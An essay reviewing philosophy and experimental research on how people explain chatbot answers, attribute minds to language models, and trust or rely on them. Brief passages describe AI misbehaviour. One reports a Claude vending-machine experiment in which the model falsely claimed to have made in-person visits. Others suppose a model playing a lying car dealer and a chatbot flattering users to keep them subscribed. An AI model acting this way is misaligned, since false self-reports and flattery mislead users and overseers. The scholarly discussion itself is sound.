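Surprising replies can also be ironic. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) tested whether people attribute irony to an AI. In the study, 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges such as "I ate fried chicken all day today", followed by "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 29 participants that the second line came from an AI companion, and the other 30 that it came from a person. The participants then classified the mismatched replies as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

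Participants were more likely to treat the same sentence as a mistake if they thought a machine had written it. Each participant saw 40 mismatched replies. Together, they classified 842 of the person's replies (about 70%) as ironic, compared with 634 of the AI's (about 55%). They put 177 of the person's replies (about 15%) down to misunderstanding, compared with 455 of the AI's (about 39%).

The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. Ironic lines produced a stronger response than literal ones between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the key word. The difference was 0.62 microvolts for the person and 0.35 for the AI. Earlier research has linked this response to the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a partial intentional stance towards AI, meaning that they attribute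 intentions to it, but less than to a human.

The brain responses are hard to interpret because Rao and colleagues read a small late response in two ways. In one comparison, they treat it as a sign that participants attributed less intention. But within the AI group, participants who thought AI more trustworthy also had a smaller late response to its irony, and the researchers take this to mean that they understood it with less effort. The classifications are clearer, but they don't show that each participant took a partial stance. The average of 55% could also come from some people who nearly always saw irony in the AI's replies and others who rarely did.

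Choosing "misunderstanding" is also weak evidence that someone has dropped the intentional stance. An AI companion that praised a user's diet because it misread "fried chicken" as "salad" would be responding sensibly to a false belief, and the intentional stance covers false beliefs. The participants who chose "misunderstanding" may have thought that the AI meant what it said but had its facts wrong.

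### Ready-made explanations

Users can also pick up explanations from the media. Lin collects slogans such as "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", and more human-like labels such as "proto-agents". Several of these began as careful arguments or analogies about one feature of the models, and became folk theories when people used them to explain everything a model does. Lin stresses that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, sometimes alongside a technical account.

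"It just predicts the next word" is the best-known mechanistic explanation. Lin accepts that it describes how developers first train a model, but objects that it leaves out the rest of the system, including further training, search tools and the company's instructions. It also fits every reply equally well, so it can't explain why the chatbot recommended one hotel rather than another. The user would need to know what in the prompt, the training or the search results favoured the first hotel.

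Some users are wrong about where an answer came from. Lin cites one study in which users confused generating text with searching for it, and another in which they misunderstood what a chatbot's memory stores. A user might blame an outdated web page for a wrong opening time, although the model never looked anything up. They might also think a chatbot brought up their divorce because it had learned about it from last month's conversation. This may or may not be right, depending on the product. Conversations don't change the model's internal numbers as they happen, but some companies store information from earlier chats and add it to later prompts.

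According to Lin, nationally representative studies of the metaphors people use for AI show that they see it as increasingly human-like. These studies are useful evidence of how people think of AI in general, but less useful for understanding how they explain a particular answer, since a person who compares AI to a friendly librarian may still blame a wrong answer on a bug.

### Taking the reply as the explanation

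Chatbots usually give supporting details with an answer, and many users take these as an account of how the chatbot reached it. In June 2024, Kim and colleagues had each of their 16 participants use ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Nine participants thought ChatGPT's replies included somewhat faithful explanations of how it reached its answers. The steps of a calculation convinced some of them, and sources convinced others. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", because it implied that the information had come from that source.

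Three participants strongly disagreed, and Kim and colleagues report that all three knew a lot about language models. One called the replies "definitely and empirically not explanations". A participant with technical knowledge thought the replies described "how a normal person would reach the answer".

Kim and colleagues' interviews suggest that people who firmly reject ChatGPT's account of itself tend to have technical knowledge, but that many people with such knowledge accept it. Kim and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that people without much knowledge of language models were especially likely to see the replies as faithful. Their numbers hardly support this, since they list five of the eight participants with low knowledge and four of the eight with high knowledge as holding this view. They also describe one of these nine as having low knowledge in one place and high knowledge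 in another.

The way people explain their own answers may help explain this. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 40 people questions about short texts and asked them to explain why their answers were correct, either in writing or by highlighting words. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 copied or paraphrased the text, and only 6 clarified something or contrasted the answer with a wrong one. The task encouraged this, because every answer was in the text. Still, when people point to a passage, they have usually read it first and got their answer from it. A chatbot's citation looks much the same, so users may assume that the chatbot also got its answer from the cited passage. Kim and colleagues warn that neither users nor anyone else can reliably check this without access to the system's internals.

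In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that users of open-ended chatbots lack a dependable way to find out what would change an answer. They argue from invented scenes and had no participants. In one scene, a clinic decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Its rule gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for raised troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and half a point for being over 65. It subtracts a point for a clear cause unrelated to the heart, and patients with two or more points see the specialist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When the blood test shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and the nurse can say exactly what changed the decision.

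The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends that the patient go ahead. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, the chatbot answers that it "depends on the overall picture". The doctor now has a list of sensible-sounding reasons but no clear idea which ones mattered. Entering the case again with only the troponin result changed would be a better test than asking the chatbot. The doctor would have to run each version several times, because the chatbot picks words partly by chance.

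## Is it a mistake to explain a language model by its beliefs and goals?

Suppose the user who asked whether to rent or buy says the chatbot recommended renting because it thought she would be moving. One friend objects that chatbots don't think. Another doesn't mind the word "thought", but changed the prompt to say she had a permanent job and found that the chatbot still recommended renting. Both friends say she is mistaken, but by different standards. Changing the prompt can show whether the possible move affected the advice, but not whether a language model can have thoughts.

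### Prediction as the test

In 1971 Dennett left open whether a chess computer really has beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that there is nothing more to having them.

The strategy of attributing beliefs and desires gives us predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we have no other practical way to get. It tells us nothing new about the lectern in a lecture room. Dennett admits that we could treat the lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, so the test may seem too easy to pass. But we already knew that the lectern would stay there, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett also describes the strategy as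 the most efficient way to predict some computers, so the effort of making a prediction matters as well as its accuracy.

Whether attributing beliefs is an efficient way to predict something seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and a sufficiently clever Martian could predict us the same way. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. A Martian physicist might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but it would miss a real pattern if it didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

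The predictions can also be imprecise. A chess player who assumes the opponent is rational usually can't predict the next move, but can narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Similarly, nobody can predict a chatbot's exact words, but a user can be fairly sure that a question about mortgages will get an answer about mortgages.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, under which explanations by beliefs and goals are justified when they unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. "It wants food" unites those behaviours, and no single chemical explanation covers just them. "It is trying to help" might pass this test for a chatbot that drafts a letter, fixes a recipe and finds a mistake in a spreadsheet. "It predicts the next word" would fail because it fits every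 reply.

### Is it only role-play?

Deflationists think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the chatbot never advised anyone to rent. But a user could still predict which words would appear on the screen, so this argument doesn't bear directly on Dennett's test.

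*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the more practical proposal that we treat a chatbot as a model playing a character. The chatbot's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. Users can therefore say what the assistant believes or wants, as they would with a character in a play, without attributing those beliefs or desires to the model. Clark and Fischer similarly describe social robots as depicted characters.

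Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes or no to each question and finally names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. (A system that privately wrote down an object first would avoid this.) They argue that the model likewise starts a conversation with many possible characters open and narrows them down as it goes.

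They also suggest how to tell apart three kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply. A model with wrong information stored in it will give much the same answer each time. For example, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final will keep saying that France are the champions. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but it will adapt its story to what each listener knows. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it. These tests don't require deciding whether models have minds, and many chatbots have a button that lets users run the first one.

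Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. They were writing about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. Today's chatbots have had a great deal of this further training, and they say it is unclear how far such training changes their conclusion.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) argues that we can predict a character in a play because an actor or author with a real mind knows how such a person would behave. If nobody is playing the chatbot's character, we need another explanation of why its behaviour is so predictable. The model may stitch together patterns from text written by people with minds. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which drift between voices, but less so for assistants that keep a steady personality while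 they search the web, take in new information and work with other programs.

Some evidence suggests that a language model has stable tendencies of its own, whatever role it plays. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated stories with language models playing the characters. At every decision, they compared the character's action with what the model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default action was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model without the persona was more cautious. This is hard to explain if the model is only role-playing, because the same caution appears under different roles. But the caution could be a trained habit rather than a belief or a goal.

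Role-play may not rule out having a mind. When two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, each can use the beliefs and desires of the other's character to predict what that character will do. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) concludes that, by standards like Dennett's, the characters are plausible candidates for having minds. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject those standards.

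Shanahan is also less of a deflationist than people often assume. He had written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that this was a point about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not a claim about what models ultimately are. He is happy to say in passing that ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote some paper. His reservation is that "belief" naturally applies to something that can check the facts, for instance by looking to see whether a pot is full of water, and a simple chatbot can't. He sees less need for caution as developers add cameras, web search and robot bodies. Many current chatbots can already search the web and examine photographs, so his reservation applies less to them.

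### The case for modest beliefs

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two common arguments against attributing mental states to models. One argument is that, given how a model works or was trained, it only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it writes. They answer that this works only if the explanation by next-token prediction competes with the explanation by beliefs and is better. Human behaviour has an explanation in terms of nerve cells, and we don't usually think that this rules out beliefs. Predicting the next word can also be a reasoning task, as when completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

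They accept that the argument is stronger against consciousness. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, so we would expect a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. Shevlin similarly distinguishes "deep" states such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily mechanisms, from "shallow" ones such as belief, which we attribute mostly because of how someone behaves.

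The other argument is that models can't have an ability if they fail at small variations of tasks they seem to have mastered. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that such failures can have other causes. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters, so the mistake is more like misreading the word than reasoning badly about it.

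Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, it can be legitimate to say that a model has beliefs and desires, as long as we mean something undemanding, such as an internal state that represents something and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. They think we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Their view rests partly on how readily people attribute beliefs to chatbots, which they treat as revisable evidence of what "belief" means. This won't persuade a deflationist who thinks that chatbots systematically fool people. Grzankowski and colleagues also concede that the undemanding account may be incomplete for human beliefs, in which case a model would have something similar to human belief but simpler.

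Whether models meet even these conditions is partly an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, but it finds the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to an entity tied to one conversation's memory rather than to the model as a whole. On this view, "it knows I might move" may be true in one conversation and false in the next.

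### Giving reasons without seeing the mechanism

A chatbot's reasons can justify its answer even though it has no view of its own workings. People have no view of theirs either. If someone asks us why 91 isn't a prime number, we say that it is 7 times 13. We know nothing about the nerve cells involved, but the answer is still good because anyone can check the multiplication. Users can check a chatbot's reasons in the same way. If the reason given is that buying a home involves large one-off fees, which someone who moves within two years has little time to recover, the user can check the fees and do the sums.

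Like any justification in Miller's sense, this one may not be why the chatbot gave its answer. Someone who had memorised a list of numbers that aren't prime could cite 7 times 13 to justify saying that 91 isn't prime, even though they answered from memory. That may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to rent. But if she wants to predict what the chatbot will tell her sister, who has different plans, she needs to know which facts affect its answer. Researchers have to test separately whether a model's stated reasons identify those facts.

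Conversation often pushes even honest people to state a belief or a wish more precisely than they held it. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" A chatbot asked why it recommended renting will likewise name one or two clear reasons, even if dozens of small influences led to the recommendation.

Justification by content also doesn't support what a chatbot says about itself. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices. Claude claimed that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A user has to know what Claude is to see that these claims can't be true, whereas they could check a claim about mortgage fees without knowing anything about Claude.

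### A case that fits and a case that doesn't

Shevlin suggests that we can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and asking what such an assistant would do. Suppose a user writes in Portuguese that she has €40, six guests and one vegetarian coming to dinner. She can expect a reply in Portuguese with a cheap menu that the vegetarian can eat, although she didn't explicitly ask for any of this. Predicting the reply from the model's internal numbers would be hopeless. Shevlin doesn't measure how often such predictions succeed, but people send chatbots incomplete requests every day and would probably stop if the chatbots rarely understood them.

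The effect of option order is harder to explain by beliefs and goals. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Should I rent or buy?" 20 times and "Should I buy or rent?" 20 times, with the same facts each time, and it recommends renting 18 times with the first wording and 11 times with the second. If the chatbot were simply weighing up the user's situation, the two numbers should be about the same, since the order gives no information about her job or savings. Her possible move was in all 40 prompts, so it can't explain the gap of seven, even though the chatbot may mention it every time. The gap is best explained by what Malle calls a cause, not a reason.

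Grzankowski and colleagues discuss real failures of a similar kind. They cite 2023 work by Ullman in which small changes to a task led models to give wrong answers about what other people believe. They also describe models' answers to an old riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. A user could have predicted this mistake by assuming that the model was matching a familiar riddle, but not by assuming that it was trying to answer the question in front of it. The riddle example is anecdotal and dates from 2024, though, so it doesn't show how often newer models make such mistakes.

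It also doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. We treat that answer as a slip and still explain most of their other answers by what they know, rather than concluding that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

When the intentional stance fails to predict behaviour, people are tempted to save it by attributing a different belief. Dennett observed in 1971 that when someone behaves unexpectedly, we first suppose that they didn't hear or didn't know something, and only later doubt that they are rational. The user could likewise say that the chatbot took "rent or buy" as a hint that she preferred renting. This might be true, because people sometimes mention their favourite first. She can test it by telling the chatbot that she tossed a coin to decide the order.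 If the order then stops affecting the answer, the test supports her explanation. If the order still matters and she thinks up another belief to account for it, she is explaining the chatbot as one could explain the lectern, by inventing beliefs to fit whatever it does.

### A standard for the evidence

These cases suggest that an interpretation of a model is good for a purpose if the expectations it produces come true. This standard doesn't require settling what models are. The user has to form her expectations before she sees the reply, because afterwards she could make any interpretation fit. The same interpretation can work well for one purpose and badly for another. "It is trying to help me" is a good guide to wording a request but a poor guide to whether a tax figure is correct, since a helpful assistant can be wrong. For trust, the user needs to test the expectation that the answer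 is right, and a rare error about the dose of a medicine can matter more than a hundred correct answers.

By this standard, the friend who retyped the prompt has a good objection. The friend who says that chatbots don't think hasn't given one yet, but may still be right, because a construal can predict well without being literally true. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether a model is conscious.

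The standard also doesn't distinguish between explanations that predict the same replies. "The chatbot wants to keep me subscribed" and "the company trained it to keep me subscribed" may both lead a user to expect flattery, but the first blames the chatbot and the second blames the company. Sometimes a new case will separate two explanations. If the chatbot always recommends renting, it may be protecting the user's savings, or it may have learned from articles written after a housing crash. The user could ask about a flat where buying is clearly safer for her savings and see whether the chatbot still recommends renting.

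## Does seeing a mind in the model make people trust it more?

Someone who says that her chatbot "thought" she was moving may predict its replies well, whether or not it can think. Many researchers still worry about such talk because they fear that people who see a chatbot as human-like will trust it too much. For this to happen, people would have to attribute a mind to the chatbot, trust it more for that reason, and act on that trust even when the chatbot is wrong. Researchers know a fair amount about what makes people see a mind in a model, but much less about what people do as a result.

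### When people see minds

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to things that aren't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that it depends on three factors:

- **Accessible human knowledge.** People know far more about humans, and especially about themselves, than about any other agent, so they use this knowledge as a default. They are more likely to do so if the thing looks or sounds human. The review article *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists voice and gestures among the features that have this effect in robots.
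- **The need to predict.** People want to understand the agents they deal with. They anthropomorphise more when uncertainty about an agent makes them anxious, or when it matters to them what the agent will do.
- **The need for company.** People who feel cut off from others are more likely to see human qualities in things.

All three factors apply to chatbots, which write fluently, are hard to predict and are available to lonely people at any hour. But the theory explains only when people see a mind in something, and they can do that without trusting it, just as they can distrust a dishonest car dealer without doubting that he has a mind.

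People also grant some mental capacities more readily than others. When psychologists ask people to rate many capacities, the ratings tend to fall into two groups, intelligence attributions (thinking, knowing and planning) and experience attributions (feelings and sensations). Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, collected such ratings from 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for intelligence, but not above adults. For experience, they rated it below infants, animals and adults, but not below robots.

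University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) describes a survey in which Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked people to rate how conscious tools like ChatGPT are, from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). The average was about 26. Two-thirds of people answered above 1, which counted as seeing "some degree" of consciousness. Colombatto says in the announcement that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", but an average of 26 is weak support for that claim.

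### Taking ChatGPT's advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT also take more of its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw one presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control it. Before or after the task, participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten were signs of intelligence, such as planning and knowing, and ten were experiences, such as fear and pleasure.

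On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who rated it higher for experience took less. The researchers describe the link with experience as weak, but when they analysed each decision separately, the coefficients for intelligence and experience were almost equal in size (0.44 and −0.45). The link with experience was weaker among people who thought ChatGPT highly intelligent.

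In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. But these participants did say they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). If the researchers had only asked people about trust, their results would have supported the common worry that seeing a mind in a model makes people trust it more.

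People who said they trusted ChatGPT more on the countries task did, however, take more of its advice (a correlation of 0.58). Their stated trust in general predicted how much advice they took less well (0.41).

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, which would explain why they are less willing to take its advice. They also suggest that when people judge an AI to be conscious, they combine ideas about its intelligence and its experience, and the effects of these ideas on advice-taking could cancel out.

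These are correlations, and several other explanations would fit. People who already follow ChatGPT's advice may call it intelligent to make sense of their habit. The intelligence items also included "knowing" and "intelligence" itself, so the main result may show little more than that people take advice from a source they think knows the answer.

Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Frequent use of ChatGPT and similar chatbots was not clearly linked to either. The first finding fits the idea that people see minds when they need company, but using a companion app might also change what people believe about other AI systems.

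### Good advice and bad advice

Whether participants relied on ChatGPT too much depends on how accurate its advice was. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants got 62.7% of the questions right on their own. The advice differed from their own answers on about 39% of the questions, and they switched answers on 58% of those.

We can use these averages to estimate how well participants' reliance followed the advice's correctness. Since participants and advice were about equally accurate, the advice must have been right in about half of the disagreements, or just over 19 per 100 questions, and wrong in about as many. Participants accepted about 11 of each, so they followed wrong advice about 11 times (over-reliance) and rejected right advice about 8 times (under-reliance). They finished with 63.1% correct, almost exactly where they had started.

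Participants who received more accurate advice didn't take more of it. They accepted 57% of corrections in the first half of the task and 60% in the second, so they didn't become more careful as they went on. By this measure their trust was badly calibrated, but it would be harsh to blame them. They got no feedback on which country was right. Each participant's advice also came from one of only ten earlier participants, so its quality may not have varied much. And they thought the advice came from ChatGPT, which would probably have done much better on country populations than a member of the public.

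The study may also overstate how much people rely on such advice, because the researchers excluded 82 people who often couldn't say what ChatGPT had just chosen. These may well have been the people who cared least about its advice.

When a correction is no better than a coin toss, accepting more corrections means adopting more wrong answers but rejecting fewer right ones. The participants who thought ChatGPT intelligent were more willing to switch, so they probably made a different mix of errors from the others, rather than more errors. With a more accurate model, their willingness to switch would have been an advantage.

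### Machines, tools and companions

To find out whether seeing a mind in a model *causes* people to trust it, researchers have to change how people see it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with three videos of under five minutes, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

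In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for physiological capacities were near the bottom of the scale in every group. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

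The companion group reported the least trust in models, at 4.31 out of 7, and the tool group reported the most, at 4.77, with the other two groups in between. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing more of a mind in models made people trust them more. The companion group had also rated models higher on cognitive capacities, and given Colombatto's results, we might have expected more trust from them. Perhaps attributing emotional capacities to models lowered their trust. The tool video may also have raised trust by telling people what models are good at.

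Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second experiment, in August 2025. They recruited 604 new participants and showed them the same videos, except for one group that again saw none. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, a response might first say that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later say that diving there is completely banned.

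The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video. Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

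As in Colombatto's study, people didn't rely on the model more when it was correct. They agreed with Theta 71% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer from memory, and some participants may have started with false beliefs that matched Theta's wrong answers. Contradictions made a much bigger difference, as participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones.

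The machine video increased this caution. People who had watched it agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent responses but still agreed with 87% of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues think that presenting models as machines may help users stay vigilant. But half of the inconsistent responses gave the right answer, so rejecting more of them meant rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones. This caution would be more useful outside the experiment if real models contradict themselves mostly when they are wrong.

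Using a model can also change how much of a mind people see in it. Among participants who watched the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave an average of 5.41, while those who rated them beforehand gave 5.83. The tool group showed a similar drop. Colombatto and colleagues found no drop in intelligence ratings after their task. One possible reason is that Theta's contradictions were visible on the screen, whereas a wrong answer about the population of Colombia looks like a right one.

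Less direct messages seem to influence people less. Stone varied whether a news story used human-like or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to language models. Readers may hardly notice a metaphor in a news story, whereas a five-minute video argues for seeing a model in a certain way.

Experiments in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of technical systems. Asked which they would personally trust, participants chose the human-like version 56.5% of the time when it presented the system as something that thinks. They had no reliable preference when the human-like version gave the system agency or used biological metaphors. In a second study, the kind of human-like wording made no reliable difference to trust.

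### A voice and a friendly manner

Companies can also make a model seem more human by changing how it communicates. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions, such as what the usual dose of the drug Levaquin is. About half only read the answers, while the others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The answers began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others, but were otherwise the same.

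The voice raised the system's score for human-likeness by less than one point out of 25. It also led people to rate the information as more accurate. This supports the worry about over-trust, because a voice doesn't affect whether the stated dose of a drug is correct. But the voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall. It also had no general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere, which was the experiment's closest measure of reliance.

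The system's use of the word "I" did not make it seem more human. It made information about medications seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but made information about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system that says "I" may sound like an expert when discussing medications, but like someone giving a personal opinion when discussing careers.

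Participants who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. However, one of the five items in the human-likeness score was competence, which people would naturally connect with trustworthiness, so some of the correlation came from how the questionnaire measured human-likeness.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of cue to compare 1,530 adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like and trusted it less. Across the generations, participants perceived the system as more human-like and accurate when it had a voice. Baby boomers were more likely to check answers about medication and health, while the youngest group was more likely to check answers about cooking. These differences may reflect what each group worries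 about getting wrong more than how human they find the system.

A friendly manner affects how human a chatbot seems more than how much people trust it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of certain traits. The traits were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) for the other 57. The table shows how much higher people rated the maximal versions than the minimal ones on a seven-point scale.

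| Trait | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable effect | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No reliable effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

How human a chatbot seems and how much people trust it can change separately, even when researchers only ask people for their opinions. Competence raised trust the most but didn't make the chatbot seem more human, while affective empathy made it seem more human but didn't raise trust.

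The effect of competence is also reasonable, since a less capable chatbot deserves less trust. The effect of warmth is more worrying, because a friendly answer is no more likely to be right. Nearly all of this effect came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no reliable difference to either rating. Most commercial chatbots are already polite, so making them friendlier may add little to how much people say they trust them.

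### Does anthropomorphism breed over-trust?

Some of the evidence that people trust a machine more when they see a mind in it comes from older research on machines other than language models. Cohn and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies that link anthropomorphism with trust in robots doing arithmetic and in chatbots on shopping sites. They also cite a 2016 finding that people's trust in human-like agents fell less after the agents made mistakes. If this also applies to language models, users who see a chatbot as human-like may keep trusting it after it makes errors, when they ought to become more careful.

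More recent results are mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Five dealt with anthropomorphism, and several of those found that it affected trust only under certain conditions or not at all. In one, warmth raised trust more than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, but competence mattered more when it was machine-like. Twenty-four of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it.

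This reliance on questionnaires probably makes anthropomorphism look more dangerous than it is. In Colombatto's study, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more, but their behaviour didn't show more trust. Colombatto and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which human-likeness affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on how accurate the advice was. Cohn's and Kadambi's experiments only collected ratings, so they can't show whether anyone adopted more wrong answers.

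Seeing a mind in a model doesn't always lead people to over-trust it. People who think a model is intelligent rely on it more, which can be sensible if the model is good at the task. There is little evidence that people rely on a model more because they think it has feelings. Shi and colleagues found in their interviews that seeing a motive behind a reply can make people more wary. The finding that a voice makes the same information seem more accurate is harder to dismiss. The next step is to test whether people who hear the voice accept more wrong answers.

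All the evidence on reliance comes from factual questions with little at stake. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts. Colombatto and colleagues expect attributed feelings to matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. The participants who often used companion apps relied less on ChatGPT's advice about the populations of countries, but they might still follow a companion's advice to leave their partner.

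## Do people predict a model's abilities as they would a person's?

Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rate ChatGPT as intelligent take more of its advice. But that rating covers the whole system, and a user has to decide whether to believe each answer. Usually she has seen the chatbot answer only a few other questions. If it explained mortgage interest well, she may assume that it can also work out her monthly payment, which would be a fairly safe assumption about a human adviser.

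### Why a few answers are enough to judge a person

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which produces consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So although an examiner can't test a student on every possible haiku, they can pick a few questions that only someone who understands the concept will get right. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

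Also, people who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones. The table gives invented success rates for two people and for two AI systems whose errors are unrelated to what people find hard.

| | Strong person | Weak person | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 99% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Hard problems | 60% | 15% | 90% | 70% |

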